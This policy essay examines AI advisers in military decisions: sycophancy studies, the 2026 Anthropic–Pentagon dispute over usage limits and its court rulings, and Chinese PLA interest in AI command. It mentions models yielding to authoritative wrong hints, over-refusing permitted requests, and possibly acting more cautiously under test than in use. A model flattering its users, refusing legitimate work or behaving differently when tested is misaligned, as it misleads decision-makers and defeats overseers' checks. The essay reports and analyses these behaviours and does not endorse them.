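Models yield more to an opinion when it comes from someone of higher rank. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models medical exam questions along with a wrong hint. A hint from a first-year student did little harm, but when the same hint came from a qualified physician, accuracy fell to between 15 and 34 percent. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that larger models also tend to yield more to experts, and that in GPT-5.4 the effect depended on how uncertain the model was. Most questions about war are uncertain. Neither study tested the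 opinions of generals, but it seems unwise to begin by telling the AI what the chairman of the Joint Chiefs thinks.

In the blockade example, suppose the AI hears the general's opinion first and repeats it half the time. The two then agree in 81 percent of cases and are both right in 63 percent, so when they agree, they are right 78 percent of the time. The AI alone would have been right more often, 80 percent of the time, if it had not heard the general's opinion.

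However, sycophancy may do less damage to decisions than to conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people say which way they were leaning on tasks such as investing or sharing money, and then let some of them talk to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who talked to it ended up further from their first leaning than people who did not, probably because it also told them things they had not considered. Most of the researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chatbot to have the opposite effect. Even a version told to be more sycophantic left people no closer to their first leaning than having no chatbot did. A comparison with 54 other models found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic.

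This is the best evidence that a president's private adviser would do more than flatter him, and it counts against the more pessimistic predictions. But the participants decided alone and didn't have to persuade anyone. A president has to argue with his generals, and an adviser that supplies 63 percent more arguments for his side could strengthen his position against them, even if it also makes him slightly more open-minded.

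Aides can reduce the problem by hiding whose plan it is. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that seven models judged people's conduct more harshly when they assessed a case from outside than when they answered the person involved. An aide could therefore present the president's preferred plan as a stranger's. This gives the aide some power of his own, since he could also word the question so that a plan he dislikes sounds like the general's.

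### Three voices or one

For a president who wants to check his generals, separate data probably matter more than a separate model. Suppose the White House's AI and the general reason independently, but both rely on military reports, which mislead them both in one case in ten. If they are still right 80 and 70 percent of the time overall, then when they agree they are right in about 84 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent without the shared bad data. Bad data in a tenth of cases therefore do as much harm as a staff that copies the AI half the time. The White House's AI can check the generals' reasoning, but to check their figures it needs other data that don't simply repeat the military's, such as satellite images from a commercial firm, an ally's reports or intelligence from an agency's own sources.

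Generals have their own reason to keep their staffs' judgment separate from the AI's. If the chairman of the Joint Chiefs can say that his planners reached their conclusion before consulting the AI, he offers the president something the AI can't provide. But generals are also tempted to let their staffs use the model first, because those staffs work faster, look more accurate, and are less likely to contradict what the White House has already read. If the planners and the president's aides rely on the same model, the aides may take their agreement as proof that the generals are finally being candid, even though the shared model could explain it.

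The vendor gains most from this arrangement, whether or not it wants to, because any bias in its model reaches the president through several sources that seem independent. Suppose the general, the president's aides and an intelligence agency all tell him that the blockade will work. If the general is right 70 percent of the time, the other two are each right 80 percent of the time, and all three have judged independently, they are right in 97 percent of the cases where they agree. If all three have passed on the same AI's answer, the figure is 80 percent, so a president who believes they judged independently will be too confident in their advice.

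## Anthropic and the Pentagon: can a company limit how its model is used in war?

A vendor can bias a model's advice without anyone noticing, sometimes including the vendor. Anthropic instead tried to influence the Pentagon openly, by prohibiting two military uses of Claude. It kept both prohibitions even when the defense secretary threatened to exclude the company. The dispute continued during a war, went before two federal courts, and was still unresolved in late November 2026. It is the best evidence so far about how much power a vendor gets from its terms of use.

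### From agreement to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the facts, setting out what neither side disputed. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks.

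Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. These terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not see what officers typed into Claude Gov and had no software that could stop them from breaking these two limits.

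In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon now wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, even if Anthropic's own policy forbade it. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth required such "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the Pentagon's strategy from that day: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

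Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Lin describes these private negotiations as respectful throughout.

The American raid on Caracas in January, which captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, made matters worse. An Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation, and press reports that Anthropic filed in court identify the operation as this raid, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) on the conservative news site RedState. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company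 did not object to the use, but defense officials began to doubt that they could depend on Claude.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's product from its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to believe both threats, because a department that considered Claude too dangerous to keep would have little reason to force Anthropic to supply it.

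Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On 3 March he signed the formal designations. On 4 March Michael, whose memo had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

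### Claude in the Iran war

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the ban, and Central Command went on using Claude through Maven to generate and rank targets, which the phase-out allowed. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which would have run to 1 September. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by wanting Claude for up to six more months while forbidding its contractors to use it.

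The Pentagon could still have been sincere. Removing a tool in the first week of a campaign is also risky, and someone can rely on the current version of a model while fearing what the next one will do. But the phase-out suggests that the military had come to depend heavily on a single supplier. Anthropic lost its strongest bargaining position about nine weeks after the ban, when the department opened its most highly classified networks to eight vendors.

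The war also helped the government in court. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case. The judges, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains vital technology in the middle of a war. Courts might be more receptive to a vendor in a dispute with the Pentagon in peacetime.

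### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that one of the laws sends disputes straight to the D.C. Circuit. The later ruling therefore came in a separate case, not on appeal from the earlier one.

Lin ruled first, on 27 August, on the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that Congress had meant covert acts, and that a company which argues openly about its contract is not an adversary. The Pentagon had also skipped the law's safeguards. Nothing showed that Hegseth had considered milder measures. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic.

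Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling also covered Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott. By then the government had conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from doing business with Anthropic. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and said it was free to choose another vendor.

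On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute at issue, 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority considered this manipulation, whatever the reason for it. RedState quotes Katsas as having no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

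Henderson thought the other verbs in the law, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", showed that "manipulate" also meant something hostile or deceptive. Otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

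| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| **Who creates the risk** | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| **Key verb** | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| **Bad motive needed?** | Yes | No |
| **Did the state punish speech?** | Yes | No |
| **Was a hearing needed first?** | Yes | No |
| **Designation** | Unlawful | Upheld |

The wording of the laws explains the first half of this table but not the rows on speech and a prior hearing. On those, the courts interpreted the same few days in February and March differently. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and had kept negotiating, so it concluded that the Pentagon acted because of the contract. Lin concluded from the insults and the timing that it acted because of the publicity. The judges did not simply divide by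 party. Lin is a Biden appointee and the two judges in the majority are Trump appointees, but Henderson was appointed by the first President Bush.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" covers a lot of ordinary software, including, in National Law Review's example, an online service that can cut off a customer who hasn't paid. It would be odd for Congress to have meant that, and Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported a different meaning. Still, Congress wrote "any person" in one law and "an adversary" in the other, and Henderson's reading leaves less of a difference between them.

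For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' defense work. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the government only had to win once. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court not to (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in favor of the executive.

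### The Pentagon's case

Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, and Congress can change the law if it dislikes what he does, but nobody elected Amodei. On this view, if the law on surveillance or autonomous weapons is too loose, Congress should tighten it, and a supplier should not do so through a contract. This is Feaver's "right to be wrong" argument again, with a company in place of the general. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same claim after the April ruling, in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, writing that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department.

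With eight vendors on its classified networks, the Pentagon could face eight sets of rules, and an officer in a hurry would have to remember which rules apply to each model. In February 2026 the Pentagon publicly denied wanting mass surveillance or weapons without human involvement. If that is true, limits on those two uses would hardly have restricted it, and it was fighting over who decides how the military uses the models.

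Michael's best evidence comes from a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He described this as an "approval role" in operational decisions, while Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any say beyond its usage policy. Both descriptions seem fair. A rule with exceptions is more lenient than a flat ban. But if a swarm of drones were approaching a base too fast for people to aim at each one, the commander might want to let software do the firing. Under the arrangement Michael describes, he would first have to reach an executive by telephone, who would have more say over the decision than most generals.

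The government also worried that Claude might fail in an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model shuts down unexpectedly and an important operation fails. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin's account describes no comparable failure in combat, but the risk would still concern a commander.

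At first the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during a battle. It dropped this claim after Anthropic explained that a deployed Claude model does not change, that Anthropic cannot access it, and that any new version must go through the Pentagon's tests before it replaces the old one. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something from the tests in a future version.

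Lin replied that the same is true of every vendor's model. That is a good argument against singling out Anthropic, but it would not much reassure a general. Chupilkin's results suggest that a model may behave more cautiously in a test than in use, so tests before purchase may indeed miss problems. The Pentagon faces this risk with all eight vendors, so excluding one does not solve it.

### Anthropic's case

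In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and where they fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Crane makers give a similar warning when they state a maximum load, and few people would call that an attempt to run the building site, even though a builder who ignores the limit may get away with it.

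Amodei's argument about surveillance was different, because there the danger comes from the model working well. Lawmakers wrote existing law on the assumption that somebody has to read what the government collects, which takes time and people. Amodei argued that AI changes what is possible in ways the law was not written to address, so "lawful" use includes more than lawmakers considered. This is a strong argument for a new law and a weaker one for letting a company decide in the meantime, although the company would be deciding only what its own product does.

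Anthropic also relied on a supplier's ordinary freedom to decline work. It never claimed that the Pentagon had to buy Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department to another vendor. If the Pentagon had only ended the contract, there would have been little to argue about in court. But it went much further, and Hegseth's boycott, read literally, would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts.

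The difference between ending a contract and blacklisting a supplier matters a great deal for the balance of power, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that keeping a limit is worth $500 million to a vendor, because its staff or its other customers care about it, and that the military contract is worth $200 million. The vendor will refuse to drop the limit if it only stands to lose the contract. Now suppose that there is also a chance, q, of a designation that would cost it another $2,000 million. It gives in when

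200 + 2,000 × q > 500

that is, when q is above 15 percent. The threat does not have to be very credible to work. Anthropic's own estimate of the damage was of this order. It expected to lose between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone, over an agreement worth at most $100 million a year.

Those losses may be smaller in practice. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin had heard a similar argument about the company's growth and gave it little weight, because her order was blocking most of the measures at the time. If a designation costs the vendor only $500 million, the vendor can hold out until q reaches 60 percent. A smaller company could not count on investors to keep funding it through a designation.

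The evidence is mixed on whether the state punished Anthropic for its speech. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, though a newspaper interview seems unlikely to make software more dangerous. But Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, and Anthropic could very probably have escaped the designation by accepting that term. Most likely, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic because of the contract dispute and went further than that because of the publicity. The two courts were reviewing different measures, so each may have been closer to the truth about the measure it reviewed.

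### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Google and xAI also accepted "any lawful use" terms, and Google's contract reportedly gives the company no veto over what the government does with its model. In January Hegseth had required this wording in every AI contract, so the companies probably had little room to bargain over it.

OpenAI's agreement reportedly includes a "safety layer", which usually means software that checks requests and can block some of them. Lin's order describes an internal memo in which Amodei called it "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day his company lost a customer, so his view deserves somewhat less weight. A safety layer could in one respect be a stronger limit than Anthropic's, because it checks requests as they are made, while Anthropic had only a contractual promise and no way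 to know whether the Pentagon broke it.

OpenAI's position may be weaker legally. If training a model to refuse tasks is manipulation, as the D.C. Circuit held, then software that blocks requests must be too. The Pentagon could use the same reasoning to designate OpenAI a supply chain risk if the two fell out. Anthropic makes a similar argument about the whole industry in its petition for a rehearing. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

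How much Anthropic's refusal could achieve depended on its rivals. If all four companies had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, force a company to comply, or manage with weaker models. Instead, Hegseth could tell Amodei that he had other vendors. Employees of two of those vendors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity, but this did not change their employers' contracts.

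### The export-control order of June 2026

The government has quicker ways to stop an AI company than a designation. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the government's new control over releases as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement.

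The June order came from another department under another law, so it is not evidence about the two limits, but it is relevant to how AI companies and the government depend on each other. The designations concerned what Anthropic could sell to the government and its contractors, while the order applied directly to the company's newest products. A vendor considering resisting the Pentagon has to consider what the rest of the government could do to it.

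Others in the government didn't always want what Hegseth wanted. In April, weeks after the ban, White House officials were talking with Amodei about working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it. Anthropic gained little from its two clauses, but officials kept returning to the company because its model did something they needed.

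### What part the generals played

The people who demanded the new terms, set the deadline, wrote the risk memo and signed the designations were all civilians. Lin's order names no serving general or admiral. Officers appear in the story mainly as users of Claude, at Central Command's headquarters and perhaps in planning for Caracas, while their civilian superiors were arranging to remove it.

Some retired officers and former civilian heads of the services filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary. The only outside brief supporting the government came from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Retired officers who sign briefs are not a fair sample of the profession, and serving officers had good reason to keep quiet in a year when Hegseth was removing generals. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether the commanders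 who used Claude wanted to keep it.

In Huntington's scheme, officers would choose the tool they use to rank targets. Here civilians chose, in the middle of a war, for reasons that had more to do with authority than with how well Claude ranked targets. They won against the vendor, at least for now, and do not seem to have needed the generals' agreement. This counts against the idea that control over military AI will naturally end up with officers.

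The dispute is much less informative about strategic advice. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have stopped a planner from asking Claude whether to blockade a port, how an enemy would respond to an air strike or when to stop a war. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Any influence Anthropic had over Claude's answers came from how it trained the model, and the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" would not have changed that.

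A company that trains a model to be cautious about escalation shapes how the product works just as deliberately as one that trains it to refuse a task. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a defense secretary who disliked the cautious advice might be able to call that training manipulation too. He would still have to find a significant risk and rule out milder measures, but the majority gave Hegseth broad discretion on both. If the ruling stands, vendors will have a reason to build advisers that the secretary finds agreeable, and any general whose staff uses one will get advice from a model trained to suit his civilian boss.

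## China: AI for a party that doubts its commanders

An American defense secretary can press vendors to build models he finds agreeable. China's leaders can influence models more directly, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and many of its suppliers answer to the Communist Party. The PLA belongs to the party rather than the state, under a rule the party calls its "absolute leadership". China is also a likely place for leaders to use AI to bypass their generals, because the PLA has admitted in print for years that some of its officers cannot command.

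### How the party runs the army

Xi Jinping, the party's leader, chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The party and the state formally have separate commissions, but the two have almost the same members, according to Fakti.bg's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals*. A further rule, the Chairman Responsibility System, channels authority over operations through Xi and his personal staff (Lim, 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*).

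Lower down, commanders share responsibility with political officers, or commissars. According to T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army paper, political officers lead the party's work in every unit from the company up. They look after morale and discipline and make sure operations follow the party's directives.

This is nearly the opposite of Huntington's objective control. Feaver's agency theory fits better. The party is the principal, and the political officer, who lives with the unit, in effect carries out what the theory calls "police patrol" monitoring.

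### The "five incapables"

Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army officer, collected the PLA's published criticism of itself for a congressional commission. As Blasko (2019), in *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities*, explains, the army compresses its main complaints into slogans. The "five incapables", from 2015, holds that some commanders cannot

- judge the situation,
- understand the intention of higher authorities,
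- make operational decisions,
- deploy troops, or
- deal with unexpected situations.

Nobody has published the number of commanders that "some" refers to. The first question in the "three whethers", a slogan from 2014, is whether the armed forces can constantly maintain the party's absolute leadership. Another is whether commanders are competent to lead in war. Party leaders therefore worry both that a general may be unable to carry out their orders and that he may not want to.

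Blasko considers the criticism sincere. It appears mostly in Chinese, for the army's own use, and chairmen of the commission have put their names to it. But by early 2015 some units were faking the candour the party had asked for. They staged "problem shows", in which they reported faults, often the same ones as in earlier training, to impress their superiors.

### What Chinese military writers want from AI

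Much Chinese writing on military AI is about decision-making. NDU Press (2025) examined 370 articles that the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, published in 2023, and found 40 on using AI for military decision-making, compared with 27 on unmanned weapons.

The army has also asked companies for such tools. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 of the army's requests for AI-related proposals from 2023 and 2024. One was for "trend prediction for certain types of events". At least one other was for a tool to help commanders with "programmatic planning" in response to "major international and domestic events". Some of the tools would help set military objectives, which comes close to strategic advice.

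The researchers connect these requests with the army's low opinion of its officers. In their summary they present this connection as the PLA's own view, but in their conclusions they say only that distrust "may" explain the interest. Armies that think well of their officers also buy similar tools.

An AI adviser could plausibly help with several of the five incapables. It could summarize the state of a battle, compare options and draft a decision. It could also make the commission's guidance available at every headquarters, so commanders could ask the model what Beijing wanted. That would resemble Rozenshtein's imagined TrumpGPT, with brigade commanders in place of civil servants. The adviser would help less with unexpected situations, where past data are a poor guide.

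Writers in PLA Daily accept AI as an assistant to commanders but not as a substitute for them. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) summarises an article from New Year's Eve 2024, which argued that AI works within limits set by its algorithms, while human commanders can respond creatively and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. Lim searched the newspaper's archive and found that the number of articles giving commanders the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of that increase reflects growing interest in the subject, since the number of articles linking AI with command roughly tripled over the same period.

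The newspaper's usual reason is that only a human can bear responsibility for a war. Western defenders of officers' judgment make a similar argument, and both raise the suspicion that a profession is protecting its own role. Lim acknowledges this possibility and also warns that the commission controls what PLA Daily prints, so the articles show the army's official position, not what its officers think.

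Some Chinese researchers have gone further in simulation. CASAWI's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab* describes an AI that takes top command in virtual battles when human commanders cannot take part. The system has no authority over real troops.

### Directing commanders from Beijing

Several foreign analysts think China's leaders may use AI to depend less on their officers. *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), by the three CSET researchers, says that leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and may be tempted to use AI in place of a "weak, inexperienced officer corps". *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) suggests that leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome disloyalty if corruption persists at the top. According to CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*,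 the PLA's plans for AI aim for highly centralised decision-making.

Beijing needs different systems for incompetent commanders and disloyal ones, though. A planning aid in a brigade's headquarters would help a loyal commander who is bad at planning. It would also help a disloyal one, who would then need Beijing less. Beijing needs its own AI adviser to bypass a commander it distrusts, with information that he has not filtered.

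That information is hard to get. Lim argues that the removal of so many generals gives the rest a reason to report only good news, and that AI that relies on their reports will repeat it. Suppose six of ten brigades are ready for war. If one of the other four falsely reports that it is ready, Beijing hears that seven are. If fear leads three of the four to lie, Beijing hears that nine are ready. An AI adviser that took the reports at face value would then plan a war for nine brigades when only six were ready.

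The commission knows that officers do this. At the end of 2025, it issued disciplinary rules that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". PLA Daily discusses poor data for AI at length, but Lim found no article that linked the problem to officers' fear of punishment. Chinese officers may not have noticed the link, or they may have been unable to write about it because that would mean blaming Xi's campaign.

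Lim notes that systems fed mainly by sensors are much less exposed to false reports. Beijing could, for example, compare a brigade's claims with its fuel use, engine hours and satellite pictures of its training grounds. That would raise the chance of detection, p in Feaver's inequality, without relying on the commander's word. The comparison would show whether the brigade's tanks had moved, but Beijing would still not know whether its officers could fight.

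### A new authority for the party to control

AI could also make it harder for the party to control its commanders. If a commander's model recommends an attack, he can cite that recommendation, and his political officer may be unable to check it. Brooks feared something similar for American appointees. A political officer who disagreed would have to reject both his colleague's judgment and the model's recommendation. He could get his own model, or the party could restrict what the commander's model may recommend, but someone would then have to supervise the engineers who work on these models.

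Larry Wortzel, a specialist on the Chinese military, told The Washington Times (2025) that making commissars equal to commanders may hinder rapid decisions with AI. The party could speed up decisions by letting commanders act on the model's advice without a commissar's signature, but it would lose a check on them.

Chinese writers discuss controlling the models mostly as a technical matter. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, report on military studies of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models the PLA has been trying out. Analysts worry about "black-box" reasoning that weakens human oversight, and about leaks and tampering. Their remedies include watermarks and stricter log-ins, which would help keep intruders out but would not let the party check whether a model's advice served its aims.

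Nouwens lists political risk among the obstacles to AI in command. But in the PLA Daily articles that Lim studied, arguments about operations outnumbered arguments about party control by more than 20 to one. The claim that the party sees AI as a rival authority therefore rests mostly on how it treats every other source of power. The public evidence for that claim is weaker than the evidence that leaders want help with poor commanders.

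### The removals since 2023

The current wave of removals began in 2023 with the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, and spread to weapons buying and two defence ministers. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of General Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking officer after Xi, and General Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Both had substantial operational experience. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that the party expelled Zhang Youxia after accusations of disloyalty and forming factions.

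The commission now has only two of its seven members, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection. Lim pointed out in August that one meeting of the party's Central Committee could fill the empty seats. The committee met in October and promoted Zhang to the Politburo, but he remained the commission's only member besides Xi (ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026). Xi may be content with a nearly empty commission, or he may be waiting until the party congress in late 2027 to fill the seats.

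As with the American removals, no public evidence links the Chinese ones to AI. Lim's suggestion that AI "may ultimately be Xi's wager" to make up for the experience he has lost is an interpretation, and it doesn't fit the timing well. A 2017 government plan already called for AI to support command and decision-making, and the requests that CSET studied date from before Zhang Youxia's fall. The removals therefore did not create the interest in such tools, though they may have increased it.

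### What Chinese suppliers can refuse

The PLA publishes many of its smaller AI projects and invites bids, often wanting results within three to six months. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, found 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Almost three-quarters were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned. State firms still got most of the money:

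| Supplier | Value of AI contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Other companies | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Some of these contracts were for decision aids. iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition company, won one for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System", and Northwestern Polytechnical University won about $167,000 to develop a system for "intelligent decision control". The university belongs to a group of seven that are overseen by a government ministry and work closely with the army, so it can hardly impose terms.

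Companies have good reasons to bid. A small public contract can lead to larger ones that the army awards by invitation, and registered suppliers can get subsidies. A company that objects to military work can decline to bid, but this gives it little influence if its model is already public. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. The army can therefore run these models without their makers' consent, though it inherits the models' leanings unless its engineers retrain them.

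The companies that fit these models into military systems are easy to replace. They also depend on the state for computing power, as the policy analyst Charles Sun argues in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, an article in The Diplomat (2026). American export controls have pushed them towards Huawei's chips, and winning army contracts is a way to show loyalty publicly. None of these studies describes a Chinese company that publicly refused to let the army use its model for a particular purpose, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, and a company that tried would have no independent court to appeal to.

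Suppliers can still deceive their customer. Shanxi 100 Trust, a company of 266 people, won some of the army's largest contracts for systems built on DeepSeek. In February 2026 the army banned it from all military procurement for a year for submitting false documents in a bid. An American contractor could also lose its contracts for fraud, so the ban is weak evidence about whether a Chinese supplier could refuse the army. But it suggests that vendors still know things their buyers don't, even where the vendors have almost no political power.

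### When a leader would go round his officers

Very little is publicly known about which AI tools Chinese commanders use. Requests and contracts show what the army wants, but the CSET researchers say they cannot tell whether the products worked or whether anyone adopted them. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) describes actual use, but only outside combat. Cheung and Lau call the adoption of DeepSeek "nascent". The sums are also small. The 2,090 awards with published values averaged about $256,000. Their total, $535.5 million, is less than three times the ceiling of Anthropic's single agreement with the Pentagon. Classified contracts could change this picture completely.

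No public source shows Xi, or anyone on his staff, using an AI adviser to check or overrule a general. The Chinese case therefore cannot confirm that AI lets leaders bypass their officers, but it helps show what leaders would need to do so. Xi appears to distrust his officers, which gives him a motive, and to have suppliers that cannot refuse him, which makes the tools easier to get. He would also need information that doesn't come through those officers, and a system that he controls rather than their headquarters.

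Xi can already dismiss disloyal commanders, but that does not give him competent ones. AI might tempt him most as a source of military competence, which is also what would be hardest to replace in the generals he has lost. Some analysts think Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli clashed with Xi by arguing that the army could not learn joint operations on a political timetable. If so, they were giving him professional military advice, while an AI adviser that relied on frightened officers' reports would probably have shown the army to be on schedule.

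## Rules proposed to keep the three in balance

In China, Xi can decide without a law who may use an AI adviser and what it may recommend. In the United States, Congress writes laws for the armed forces and funds them, so it could limit the power a vendor, a general or a president gains from AI. Most proposals so far concern weapons and targets, and they would need some changes to have much effect on strategic advice.

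### Making vendors replaceable

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for reducing suppliers' leverage. Wei and Shu call the problem "supplier boundary control", meaning that a supplier's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can change what a military is able to decide, even though the supplier has no command authority. They also describe a slower effect, in which officers and buyers adjust their expectations to whatever the main supplier's model will do. For example, a planner who knows that the model refuses questions about power grids may eventually stop thinking about power grids.

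They want the state to keep "decision sovereignty", which means control over how it uses AI outputs, which model and version it runs, when the model refuses, what the logs record and who gives final approval. Having a person approve each decision is not enough, in their view, if the vendor has already determined which options that person sees. Their design has six layers:

1. An input layer labels data with their source and uncertainty.
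2. One or more models, from any supplier, produce options.
3. A state-owned layer puts the answers into a common format, chooses which model does which task, and switches to another if one fails.
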